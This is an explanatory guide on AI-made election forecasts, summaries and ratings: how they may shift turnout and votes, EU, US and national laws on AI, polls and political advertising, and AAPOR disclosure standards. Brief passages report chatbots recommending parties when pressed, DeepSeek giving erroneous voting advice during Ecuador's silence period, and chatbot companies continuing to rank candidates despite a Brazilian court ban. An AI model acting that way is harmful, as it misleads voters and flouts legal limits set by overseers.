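The same forecast can make a race sound close when stated as a vote share and settled when stated as a chance of winning. Suppose a model projects that candidate A will win 52 percent of the two-party vote, with a typical error of 2 points. A loses only if the model has overestimated A's share by more than 2 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, A has an 84 percent chance of winning.

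*Projecting Confidence*, a 2020 paper by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, compared the effects of showing people a candidate's chance of winning and showing them the projected vote share. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain of the outcome, and many participants confused the two numbers. Participants then played a game in which voting cost money but could help their side win a payout. Lopsided odds reduced voting, while differences in projected vote share had no clear effect. The researchers also found that Americans who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report having voted, and they raised the possibility that forecasts had hurt Hillary Clinton, the favourite.

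It is disputed whether the game's results apply to real elections. In the game, players vote for a payout, whereas many citizens vote out of duty or habit. The 2016 finding is a correlation, and people who follow politics less may be more likely both to expect an easy win and to stay at home.

Evidence from real elections is divided on whether close polls raise turnout. Alan Gerber, Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues showed Americans different polls before the 2010 elections for governor, some suggesting a close race and some not. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but not their turnout. A much larger repeat in 2014 also found little effect. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied Swiss referendums, using daily counts of postal votes in Geneva, and found that turnout rose right after a closer poll was released. The effect of close polls was largest where newspapers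 covered them most.

The biggest effects come from France, where some overseas territories used to vote after mainland exit polls had effectively revealed the winner. A reform then moved their vote a day earlier. Rebecca Morton and colleagues found that knowing the likely result cut turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner.

The studies are consistent with each other if the effect depends on how settled the race looks. Small changes in how close a race seems may have little effect on turnout, whereas near-certainty about the result keeps many people at home. A poor AI forecast can create false certainty. The Verasight simulation of the 2026 Senate races had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin, and errors of that size would make a tied race look like a lead of 10 points or more nearly one time in four.

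Some voters use forecasts to avoid wasting a vote. In Germany, a party generally needs 5 percent of the national vote to enter parliament, so supporters of a party forecast to get 4 percent have a reason to vote for another. Their switching may push the party below 5 percent even if the forecast was wrong.

### What a summary leaves out

The effect of selected information is harder to isolate because every answer has to leave something out. Readers are also less likely to look further once they have a summary. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that, in searches from March 2025, people who saw an AI summary clicked through to other websites less often than people who did not.

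Research that predates chatbots gives reason to take the order of a list seriously. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported experiments with more than 4,500 undecided voters in the United States and India, in which they reordered search results to put pages favouring one candidate first. They concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 percent or more. That figure is the relative growth in a candidate's support within the experiment, not the share of voters who changed sides.

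The findings on LLMs conflict. In 2024, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with LLMs that had no instructions to favour anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. The 43-model study, which had more participants and a comparison group without a chat, found no such shift. But it covered policies rather than candidates, and a model's political lean could matter for one and not the other.

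A summary can also mislead by its tone, since LLMs tend to soften parties' political language, as Peters and colleagues found.

An AI's selection of information can also benefit voters. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials in which people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching the web. A voter who changes sides after learning what a party proposes has not necessarily been misled.

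### How many voters ask chatbots

The most quoted figure comes from a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,499 adults, conducted around the time of the July 2024 general election. It found that 32 percent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to find political information. The paper on political knowledge gives the 13 percent as an upper figure ("as many as").

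Before the Dutch election of October 2025, AlgoSoc asked 1,220 people how likely they were to consult a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues (*1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI*, 2025). In the United States, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a poll of registered voters, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey from three weeks before the midterms.

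| Country and date | Question | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, July 2024 | Used a chatbot for political information | 2,499 | 13% of eligible voters |
| Netherlands, October 2025 | Likely to ask for election advice | 1,220 | 10% |
| US, May 2026 | Plan to seek political information | 1,892 | 15% of registered voters |
| US, October 2026 | Use a chatbot for information on the 2026 elections | 5,273 | 8% of adults |

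These surveys asked about different things, so they do not show a trend. The two American figures suggest that more people planned to use a chatbot than did, although some may have turned to one only in the last fortnight.

In the Dutch survey, 17.2 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI, compared with 8.4 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9 percent of those over 55. In the United States, caucusai found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to do so. Because young people vote less often, chatbots probably reach a larger share of eligible voters than of actual voters.

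AlgoSoc extrapolated its 10 percent to about 1.8 million Dutch citizens. That seems to apply the share to the whole population of 18 million, including children. The country has a little over 13 million eligible voters, and 10 percent of them is about 1.3 million.

People ask AI for information much more often than they ask it for a decision. In a later survey reported by Spill, 4.5 percent of respondents said they had used AI to help decide whom to vote for, while 35.8 percent of political uses were to check facts. Most of the 13 percent may never have received anything like a recommendation.

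### A worked estimate

An invented election shows how these figures combine:

candidate's gain = share of voters who consult × (share of them who switch to the candidate − share who switch away)

Suppose 13 percent of voters consult a chatbot, 3 percent of those switch to candidate A, and nobody switches away from A. A gains 0.13 × 0.03, or 0.39 percent of the vote. If all those votes come from A's rival, candidate B, then B loses 0.39 points and the margin between them moves by 0.78. If they come from smaller parties, the margin moves by only 0.39.

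Advice rarely favors only one side, and switches in opposite directions cancel out. The next table uses the same 13 percent and 3 percent but divides the switchers between A and B.

| Switchers who go from B to A | Switchers who go from A to B | A's gain, in points | Change in the margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
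| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot changes as many votes in the last row as in the first, but the result stays the same because its errors cancel out. An election is therefore affected more by whether a chatbot's errors consistently favor the same parties than by how many errors it makes. In the Dutch regulator's test, two parties came first in more than half of the cases, and errors like that don't cancel out.

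The 3 percent is an assumption, but the experiments help check it. The American models in the *Nature* study won a net 1.4 to 2.1 percent of the people they talked to, so 3 percent is high for a presidential race. It is low for Canada, where the largest gain was 7.2 points. If 13 percent of voters consult a chatbot, those results would give a candidate 0.18 to 0.94 points, assuming every chatbot argued for the same candidate and the effect did not fade. If we count only the 4.5 percent of voters who ask for help with the decision, and a net 1 percent of them move, the gain is 0.045 points. The estimate therefore ranges from about 0.05 to 0.94 points, and most ordinary use probably falls near the low end.

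Effects this small can matter in a close election. In a constituency with 50,000 votes, the effect in the first row of the table would give A 195 more votes and change the margin by up to 390. Labour won the London seat of Hendon by 15 votes in 2024. In Germany's 2025 election, the small party BSW missed the 5 percent threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 10,000 votes out of almost 50 million. If 13 percent of German voters had consulted chatbots, advice that turned one in every 650 of them away from BSW would have been enough to keep it out. There is no evidence that this happened, but Gemini hardly ever recommended the party when the researchers in Rome tested it after the election.

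### Choosing how and when to publish

Nobody can predict precisely how far a given assessment will move voters, so publishers should avoid formats that make the assessment look more certain than it is.

A range is better than a single number if it reflects the method's past accuracy. Suppose a simulated forecast puts a candidate 4 points ahead. Given the typical error of 8.3 points in the Senate test, the 95 percent range runs from 12 points behind to 20 ahead. A newsroom that doesn't want to print that range should not print the 4-point lead. Newsrooms should also give the projected vote share before any chance of winning, and "loses about one time in six" is harder to mistake for a vote share than "84 percent".

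For a debate score, the range should cover the scores from the prompts and models the newsroom tried. If candidate A scores between 6.1 and 6.8 and candidate B between 5.9 and 6.7, the headline should be that the AI found no clear difference.

A ranking without scores is worse than scores alone. If five candidates score 6.4, 6.3, 6.3, 6.2 and 4.1, a list from first to fifth makes the gap between first and second look as large as the gap between fourth and fifth. It also puts one candidate first because of a tenth of a point. A publisher can list candidates in ballot order, show the scores on each criterion separately and say which differences are larger than the method's error. A tool that matches voters to parties should show how closely every party matched.

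Timing matters partly because effects fade. If a third of an effect remains after 30 days and it fades by the same percentage each day, about 77 percent remains after a week, so publishing a week earlier reduces the influence only modestly. That calculation relies on one follow-up, and the real decline may be faster at first.

The better reason to stop publishing before an election is that a candidate needs time to reply to a wrong rating, and the newsroom needs time to find the fault and tell the same readers. AlgoSoc notes that many people turn to voting advice tools only days before an election, so a late error reaches them as they are deciding. A reasonable rule is to publish no new AI ratings or simulated forecasts in the last week. Where many people vote early or by post, that week should be the one before voting begins, since the Geneva data show how quickly postal voters can react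 to a poll.

### Withholding analysis also influences voters

An editor who withholds a rating that shows the challenger winning a debate helps the incumbent. Without a newspaper forecast, voters may rely on a party's selective leaks or a betting site, while campaigns and wealthy donors still have their own analysis. The German threshold shows that voters can have good reasons to want a forecast. In the Swiss evidence, news of a close race can also bring people out to vote.

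This objection is sound, so withholding an assessment can't be treated as neutral, but that doesn't mean every assessment should be published. Any number that voters believe can influence them, but it is useful to them only if it is accurate. A good poll late in a campaign can both influence and inform voters. An untested AI rating may influence them just as much while giving them almost no information, so they lose little if it is withheld.

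The newsroom can also withhold the score and still publish the debate transcript, checked quotations and a comparison of what each candidate proposed, all of which readers can judge for themselves.

The remaining danger is that editors will hold back results they dislike. To prevent this, they can decide before seeing any result which tests an assessment must pass and the latest date it can be published, and commit to publishing whatever passes. If an assessment then fails, the newsroom should report that it ran one and why it dropped it, without giving the score.

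## Finding out which laws apply

An accurate assessment can still break the law, for example if it is published too close to voting day or uses data that voters never agreed to share. Separate laws cover AI, advertising, data protection and elections. An analyst can find out which ones apply by answering four questions about the output.

| Question | Laws to check |
|---|---|
| What is it: a description, a forecast, a poll, or advice to a voter? | AI law and poll law |
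| Who will see it, and did anyone pay to put it in front of them? | AI law and advertising law |
| Whose data does it use? | Data protection law |
| When and where will it appear? | Election law in each country where voters will read it |

Suppose a French news site wants to publish a simulated forecast of the spring 2027 presidential election, using personas built from 2,000 readers' survey responses. The editor's first two answers point to France's poll law and the European Union's rules on AI and advertising. The third points to data protection law, because the survey responses reveal how readers vote, and the fourth to France's ban on publishing polls just before a vote.

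### The AI Act's election category

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to assess and reduce risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes systems whose output people do not see directly, such as tools that organise a campaign's volunteers.

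These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, after the French presidential election. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026), a system falls into this category only if its maker intends it to influence the election and people see its output directly. The maker's stated purpose, including what it promises in its advertising, determines intent, regardless of the system's actual effect. A party's persuasion chatbot is therefore high-risk even if it changes no votes, while a forecast that leads thousands of people not to vote is high-risk only if its maker meant it to influence them.

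| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| AI that codes speeches or adverts for a news report | No, if it only serves to inform |
| Academic model of voting behaviour | No |
| Simulated focus group inside a party | No, because voters don't see the output |
| Chatbot that a party builds to win voters over | Yes |
| AI tool that names a voter's closest party | Yes |
| Questionnaire with fixed scoring that does the same | No, because it does not count as AI |
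| General chatbot that declines to give voting advice | No |
| General chatbot that recommends a party | Probably |

The draft's examples do not include published forecasts or debate scores. The closest example is a sociological agency that uses AI to collect, analyse and present information objectively. Its system stays outside the category as long as its only function is to inform. The French site's forecast would probably fall outside too, since under the draft most media outlets do, except those that are run by a party, tied to a campaign or offer voting advice applications.

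The draft is stricter on voting advice than Stockinger and colleagues expected. It classes voting advice applications that use AI as high-risk, while a tool such as Wahl-O-Mat, which compares answers by a fixed rule, would probably fall outside the Act. That gives publishers another reason to use a published formula for matching.

General chatbots are the hardest case. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by a network of groups that support democracy, interprets the draft to mean that a general chatbot without safeguards can count as a voting advice tool. It criticises the drafters for not stating this prominently and asks them to specify which safeguards are enough. This matters because LLMs usually recommended a party when the researchers in Rome pressed them. A chatbot that declines at first and then recommends a party at the third request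 nominally has the safeguard the draft gives as an example, but it still gives voting advice.

The network also wants the category to cover systems that analyse voter data when their results feed directly into messages to voters. The draft already covers the system that targets the adverts, so the change would mainly affect the company that builds the profiles. It would also close a loophole that is easy to use, in which a campaign buys the analysis and the targeting from separate firms.

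The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not bind the courts, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the national authorities enforcing the Act are expected to follow them.

Some lighter duties already apply. The law firm Steptoe says that the 2026 changes left most of the Act's transparency rules in place from 2 August. Under Article 50, a chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editor checks an AI-written debate analysis therefore doesn't have to mention AI under this article.

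### When analysis becomes political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) sets rules for political advertising and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages by or for a party or candidate, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else if they are both likely and designed to influence an election. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are exempt, and so is editorial content unless a third party pays for it.

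The legal status of the same forecast can therefore change depending on who publishes it and whether anyone pays. If the French site publishes it as journalism, the regulation doesn't apply. If a candidate pays the site to publish it, it is a political advert. If the site publishes it unpaid and the candidate's party then buys promotion for the article, the promoted version can become a political advert. A party that posts a flattering simulated poll on its own page, without paying anyone, does not have to label it, because the labelling rules cover only paid services.

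Each political advert must carry a label with:

- a statement that it is a political advert
- the sponsor's name and, where relevant, that of whoever controls the sponsor
- the election or law-making process it concerns
- whether the sponsor or publisher targeted it at particular people
- a transparency notice, or directions to one.

The notice states how much was paid, whether the money came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU, when the advert was published and, where possible, how many people saw it. Publishers must keep these notices for seven years. In the last month before an election, larger publishers have 48 hours to deal with a complaint that an advert breaks the rules.

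The required details cover money and targeting, but not how the figures in the advert were calculated. A paid advert could carry a complete label and still quote a simulated poll without mentioning that no voter took part. An analyst who supplies figures to a campaign should therefore not rely on the label to explain them.

### Political opinions as protected data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data that reveal a person's political opinions belong to a special category, along with data on health and religion. Nobody may process such data unless a specific legal exception applies. The most useful exceptions for analysts cover explicit consent, information that people have clearly made public themselves, and research with safeguards. National laws add exemptions for journalism.

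The EU's protection of sensitive data also covers guesses. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, and in 2023 that it applies whether or not the information is correct. If a campaign's AI infers from a woman's postcode and shopping that she votes Green, the campaign holds protected data about her even if she votes for someone else.

Coding party manifestos raises few legal problems, because a party is not a person. Politicians' posts on public accounts usually fall under the exception for published views. The French site's survey answers need more care, because the readers must have agreed to this particular use, including the transfer of their answers to an AI company. Agreeing to take part in a survey does not automatically cover making a digital twin. Personas drawn from a table of traits, like those in Verasight's Senate test,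 avoid the problem if no persona can be traced to a real person.

The GDPR allows countries to let parties compile data on people's political opinions for elections, with safeguards. Spain did this, but its Constitutional Court struck down the provision in 2019 because it lacked adequate safeguards. The 2024 regulation bans targeting online adverts through profiling that uses political opinions or other special-category data, and it requires separate, explicit consent to use any personal data for targeting. The campaign in the example above could not lawfully use its guess to choose which advert the woman sees.

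These rules could have made it harder to test AI for bias, because a tester may need to know people's politics or ethnicity to see whether a system treats them differently. The 2026 changes to the AI Act address this by letting makers and users of any AI system process special-category data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Previously, only makers of high-risk systems could do so. The exception covers bias that is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's lean towards one party would qualify. Testers can often avoid needing real people's data by using invented voters, as the Dutch regulator did.

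### Poll laws and silence periods

Many countries require pollsters to publish their methods, ban new poll results shortly before a vote, or do both. The EU's advertising rules leave such bans to national law.

Spain bans the publication of polls in the five days before voting. For the election of 29 November 2026, the last polls could appear on Monday the 23rd. A published poll must state who commissioned it, how the pollster chose the respondents, the sample size, the margin of error, the questions and how many people did not answer each one. France requires similar details and bans publishing polls or commentary on them on the day of each round and the day before. Ecuador's ban lasts ten days, and its media must also observe a 48-hour silence.

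French law defines a poll as a statistical survey that questions a sample of a population. On a literal reading, a fully simulated forecast is not a poll, because nobody was questioned. The French site could then publish it on the eve of the vote and leave out the methods that a real pollster must disclose. A hybrid sample that includes real interviews would more likely count as a poll. Fewer rules therefore apply to results with less human evidence, although readers need more rules for them. Spain's list of required details has a related weakness, because a simulation can supply a sample size, a margin of error and even a number of "non-answers" that describe a model rather than real respondents.

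Legislators could fix this by extending the definition to any published estimate of how a population thinks or will vote, whatever the method. Such a rule would also cover ordinary statistical forecasts, so it should require disclosure of the method and leave the length of any ban to be decided separately.

In *Inteligencia artificial y elecciones*, Curvale describes asking five chatbots who would win Ecuador's presidential runoff and whom to vote for. She asked on the morning of the vote, 13 April 2025, when both the poll ban and the media silence were in force. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama gave neither a prediction nor a recommendation. DeepSeek gave both, but it confused the runoff with the 2023 election. It told users who opposed the movement of former president Rafael Correa to unite behind Daniel Noboa or Jan Topic, who was not on the ballot.

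Curvale asked each question once, so the test cannot show how often a chatbot would answer this way, and companies have since replaced the models. The test still shows a gap in the law, because a newspaper that printed DeepSeek's advice that morning would have risked a penalty, while a private reply to one user probably does not count as publication. Enforcement would also be hard, because the company is abroad and checking for breaches would mean reading millions of private conversations.

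Curvale considers four responses: extending silence periods to chatbots, requiring a disclaimer, making companies reveal their rules for election questions, and leaving things as they are. She thinks the most workable for now is a disclaimer combined with voluntary openness, although she doubts that disclaimers have much effect. A disclaimer would not have corrected DeepSeek's mistake about the year. Disclosing the companies' rules would be more useful, because outsiders could then test a chatbot against those rules without reading anyone's conversations. Brazil's ban on recommendations goes further than any of these.

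A chatbot that repeats a real poll is harder to defend legally than one that makes its own guess. France's two-day ban covers circulating a poll by any means, even if it was first published earlier, although pages already online may stay there. A company could reasonably stop its chatbot from quoting polls to French users during the ban. An analyst who publishes in several countries should check the ban in each. Bans are harder to enforce against foreign publishers. An Andorran newspaper, for example, prints Spanish polls during Spain's ban.

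### Why the United States has few mandatory rules

The First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects political speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government must usually prove that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass this test.

In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court struck down, on First Amendment grounds, a law that Alabama had used to prosecute a newspaper editor for an election-day editorial urging people to vote a certain way. The state argued that voters needed protection from last-minute charges that nobody had time to answer, much the same reason that other countries give for silence periods. In 1988, a federal appeals court also rejected a Washington State law that kept exit pollsters 300 feet from polling places. A U.S. ban on publishing AI forecasts in the last week before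 an election would almost certainly fail for similar reasons.

Disclosure rules have a better chance of surviving in court, but mainly when they cover paid campaigning. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court removed limits on companies' election spending but upheld the requirement to say who paid for an advert. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. Courts would probably be suspicious of a law that forced a newspaper to print the prompt behind its debate score, because that would compel the newspaper to speak.

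It is less certain how far this protection extends to chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. If other courts agree, states could regulate a chatbot's voting advice more easily than a newspaper's endorsement. But users have a right to receive information, and a company could defend its chatbot on that ground.

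General laws on fraud and defamation still apply to AI analysis, but they punish only certain kinds of falsehood and don't require anyone to show that a simulated poll is accurate. Such requirements come largely from professional codes such as AAPOR's, which can be stricter because members accept them voluntarily.

### Namfrel's case against a ban

The Philippine election monitor Namfrel preferred a code of conduct to a law. It worried about free speech, the pace of change and enforcement, and feared that a ban would block useful applications of AI in running elections. It drew up its principles at a meeting in June 2024 with technology companies, academics, other monitoring groups and the election commission, Comelec. Under these principles, candidates would register their plans to use AI and accept audits, and anyone who published AI-made election content would disclose the funding, the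 technology and the data about the target audience.

The EU's timetable supports Namfrel's point about the pace of change. Legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024, but its election duties will start in December 2027, by which time companies will have replaced most of the chatbots that prompted the concern. The speech objection is also sound, though it is stronger against a ban than against a duty to disclose.

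The difficulty of enforcement is a strong argument against a ban on AI. Officials would have to prove that AI made a given text or image, and Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity* that no reliable method can do this quickly and accurately enough. But a code binds only those who sign it, and whoever monitors it also has to detect undisclosed AI.

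Evidence on compliance is mixed. Chatbot companies kept ranking candidates after a Brazilian court banned it, while Nordic newsrooms have largely followed the voluntary Lausanne standards. But the cases differ in more than legal force, since the newsrooms are few, local and dependent on their audience's trust, whereas the companies are mostly foreign and the court's rule was unclear.

Binding rules suit duties that officials can check with ordinary records, such as publishing the number of people interviewed, while codes are better for matters of judgement, such as whether a debate prompt is fair. Comelec could enforce a rule on publishing interview numbers without having to detect AI. It could ask a pollster for its interview records, and a company that had simulated its respondents would have none.

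## Writing the disclosure

AAPOR's amended code of ethics requires much more disclosure than the EU's AI Act, which lets a newspaper not mention its use of AI once an editor has checked the text and taken responsibility for it. The code covers studies of speeches, posts and broadcasts as well as surveys, and any newsroom can use its list of what to disclose.

### What AAPOR requires at release

Researchers have to disclose the listed items when they release results, whether to the public or only to a client. The table applies the items about AI to the newsroom that compared 10,000 campaign adverts.

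| What researchers must disclose | The newsroom's answer |
|---|---|
| The task the AI performed, such as interviewing, generating answers, cleaning data or coding | It labelled each advert as an attack or not |
| At which steps people validated the AI's work, and how | Two journalists coded a random sample of 690 adverts |
| The number of human responses | None, because the newsroom interviewed nobody |
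| Whether people, software or AI did the coding, with the name of any AI platform and its settings or decision rules | The model's name, the temperature of zero and the codebook |
| The number of human coders, and how well they agreed if anyone measured it | Two coders, who agreed on 90 percent of the sample |
| The study's limits, including those of the AI tools | The model mislabelled one party's adverts more often |

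The full list, which also covers sponsors, dates and weighting, appears as a checklist in AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure*.

Researchers who don't know what the AI did, or how anyone checked it, must disclose that too. If a pollster buys interviews from a company whose software removes suspected bots, and the company won't say whether a person reviews the removals, the pollster has to write "unknown". Readers learn that real voters may be missing from the sample, and the pollster has a reason to find a more open supplier. However, a pollster who wrote "unknown" for both the task and the checks would still comply.

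More seriously, the code requires researchers to describe how they validated the AI but not what they found. The newsroom could report that 40 percent of party A's adverts and 30 percent of party B's were attacks, add truthfully that two journalists had coded 690 adverts, and omit that the journalists' labels had shown the difference to be false. That would break a separate rule against interpretations that researchers know to be inconsistent with their data, but readers would have no way to notice. Rothschild and colleagues offer model disclosure statements with the same weakness. In one, researchers report correcting the AI's codes "where necessary" but not how often they did so.

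The task force advises against reporting how many AI instances a study used, because the number depends on technical choices and is a poor guide to quality. Yet its example disclosure for a simulation opens with a count of 500 synthetic responses. The disclosure adds that nobody can calculate a margin of error from them, which is more useful than the count.

### Who needs the longer list

Most readers want to understand a result and its likely faults. Other researchers may want to reproduce it, and for them the task force adds "enhanced" items:

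- how the researcher reached the model (directly, through its maker's own chatbot, or inside another company's survey platform)
- the dates of use
- whether the system remembered earlier exchanges
- known biases, and the reason for choosing this model
- the model's name and version, and any extra training it had for the task
- the settings, prompts, standing instructions and code, and any documents the model looked up.

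Each item could explain a strange result in the advert project. If the model kept earlier adverts in memory, a run of harsh ones might change how it labelled the next. A survey platform can alter a model's behaviour in ways its customers can't see. The dates matter because a company can release a new version of a model under the same name.

The task force urges academic journals to make these items a condition of publication. A reporter rarely needs all of them, but anyone who publishes a finding about a party should give the version, the dates and the prompt, because the party may dispute the finding and its staff can't rerun the analysis without those details. The code already requires researchers to disclose their instructions to chatbots, though that passage is mainly about interviews.

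Researchers who use a third-party platform may not be able to find out the model's version or settings. The task force tells them to report what they can, explain what is missing and link to any documentation. It also wants survey companies to publish these details but cannot require them to.

AAPOR is building an online form that should take a few minutes to complete if researchers kept records as they worked. Without records, a newsroom may not be able to tell in December which version of a chatbot it used in October. The disclosure list will probably change, because AAPOR (2026) now reviews its code more often than every five years to keep pace with AI.

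### Two statements for the advert project

Here is an inadequate statement of a familiar kind:

> We used artificial intelligence to analyse 10,000 campaign adverts. Our journalists reviewed the results. AI can make mistakes.

An adequate one takes more than a minute to read:

> We collected every video advert that the two parties published online from 1 September to 31 October, 5,000 from each party. On 3 and 4 November we used an AI model [name and version] to label each advert as an attack or not, based on its transcript. Our definition of an attack and our instructions to the model are below. Our staff have not read most of the adverts. Two journalists separately labelled 690, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's labels. They agreed on 90 percent (0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and settled the rest together. Measured against their labels, the AI correctly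 labelled nine in ten of each party's attacks, but it wrongly labelled 20 percent of party A's other adverts as attacks, and only 5 percent of party B's. Its uncorrected figures were 40 percent attacks for party A and 30 percent for party B. After correcting for its errors, we estimate 29 percent for each. The true gap could be as large as about 6 points in either direction, so we cannot say which party attacks more. We tried 15 combinations of model and prompt, which gave uncorrected gaps of 1 to 14 points. The transcripts leave out pictures and music, so we missed attacks that appear only in images. The model's maker does not publish its training texts, so we do not know what material about these parties it was trained on. We interviewed no voters, and our figures do not show how the adverts affected anyone.

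In the first statement, "analyse" could mean that the AI drew a chart or tidied the prose, whereas the second makes clear that every figure began as an AI label. "Reviewed the results" could mean that an editor glanced at the totals, but most readers would assume a more thorough check. The second statement discloses that staff did not read most of the adverts, and it includes the sample size, the random draw and the separate coding, which make this acceptable.

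Readers need to know that the AI's mistakes mainly affected party A, because those mistakes produced the apparent lead. "AI can make mistakes" is true of every AI system, so it is too general to explain this. With both the raw and corrected figures, readers can see how much the correction changed the results.

Readers who think that criticism of a voting record is fair comment can see from the definition how the newsroom classed it. Party A's staff can use the version, dates and instructions to run the analysis again. The range of 1 to 14 points shows that the newsroom did not pick the combination that made the best headline. The code requires missing information to be marked "unknown", and the disclosure does this for the training texts too, although the code does not list them. The code does not require the error rates either.

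### Where the statement belongs

Under the code, researchers must make a reasonable effort to let readers find the information without following several links. Readers can still miss a disclosure that is on the right page. Axios first reported one study as an ordinary poll, although the study explained its simulation in a closing paragraph.

The essential fact should therefore be in the same sentence as the number. The newsroom could write, "About 29 percent of each party's adverts were attacks, according to an AI model whose errors we measured on 690 adverts and corrected." Anyone who copies the sentence will then include the disclosure. Charts need a similar line in the image itself, because people share them without the article. The full statement can go at the end of the article, with a link to the codebook and prompts.

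### The exemption for AI-written text

The task force does not generally require researchers to disclose that AI helped draft a questionnaire or write a report. It reasons that readers can inspect the finished product themselves, so they have less need to know how it was made.

This is sound for a questionnaire. Twenty questions take a few minutes to read, and a leading question is leading whoever wrote it.

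But if a newspaper uses AI to condense 40 half-hour speeches into a 300-word summary of a candidate's campaign, readers can judge its accuracy only by comparing it with 20 hours of speeches. Otherwise, they will not notice that it left out a change of position on pensions, or that it merged two promises into one that the candidate never made. The task force warns that AI summaries can contain invented material, oversimplify and omit caveats.

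Evidence from newspapers also counts against the exemption. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that an AI detector flagged about 9 percent of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or wholly AI-generated. Flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims. Newspapers had published those claims, so editors' checks had not caught them. Small local outlets used AI more, so a shortage of editors may explain part of the difference.

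Readers also can't tell which articles need a closer look. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, cite studies in which people trying to identify AI-written text were right only 50 to 55 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

People are more likely to compare a summary with the speeches if they know that AI wrote it, and errors are corrected only after someone makes that comparison. Disclosure is therefore useful even if, as a defender of the exemption could argue, publishers are already responsible for their errors. Steigenberger's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* explains that the British press regulator IPSO applies its code to all published content, whatever tools produced it. An invented promise would break the code's accuracy rule with or without a disclosure.

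Whether readers can see what the AI worked from is a better test for disclosure than whether they can see the product. A newsroom need not disclose using AI to correct grammar or draft a question that it prints in full. It should disclose using AI to condense speeches, interviews or unpublished tables, and explain what a person checked, including whether anyone looked for omissions. Disclosure matters less for a summary printed beside the poll tables it describes, since readers can compare the two.

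The code may already cover some campaign summaries, because it requires researchers to disclose AI that helped select, code or analyse content. Researchers would then have to mention the AI if they called the summary a content analysis, but not if they called the same text a report.

### Rules in parliaments and newsrooms

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU, 2024), the worldwide organisation of parliaments, advises parliaments in its guidelines to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used". The IPU's companion text for members of parliament lists clear communication about when and how they use AI among its essential principles.

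This advice covers written text, which AAPOR largely exempts. If a label gives only the tool and version, such as "Prepared with GPT-5.4", readers cannot tell whether the AI corrected the spelling or wrote the argument, or whether anyone checked the figures. The version is still worth recording because, if someone discovers that one release misquotes legislation, parliamentary staff can find every document that relied on it.

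News organisations differ on when to tell readers about AI use. The *Asahi Shimbun*, a Japanese daily, adopted rules on 1 November 2026 that divide AI use into support, organising and generating. The newspaper explains AI's role to readers when generation plays a large part, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026).

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, puts more weight on review. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that AP journalists may use AI for translation, headlines and document summaries, but a journalist must review every output. In an earlier update, the agency had promised to indicate clearly when it used AI to translate a story.

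The BBC's guidance requires any use of AI to be "transparent and clear to the audience", as quoted by the broadcasting trade site IBC. The BBC distinguishes direct disclosure, which people see with the content, from indirect disclosure in credits or terms and conditions. It requires direct disclosure where AI risks materially misleading people.

A newsroom needs both kinds of rule, because the Asahi and AP rules mostly cover who wrote the words, while AAPOR's cover who produced the data. If a journalist writes an article by hand about adverts that AI has labelled, the Asahi's rules might class the labelling as organising and not require an explanation. If AI writes the report on a poll of real people, AAPOR's code does not generally require disclosure.

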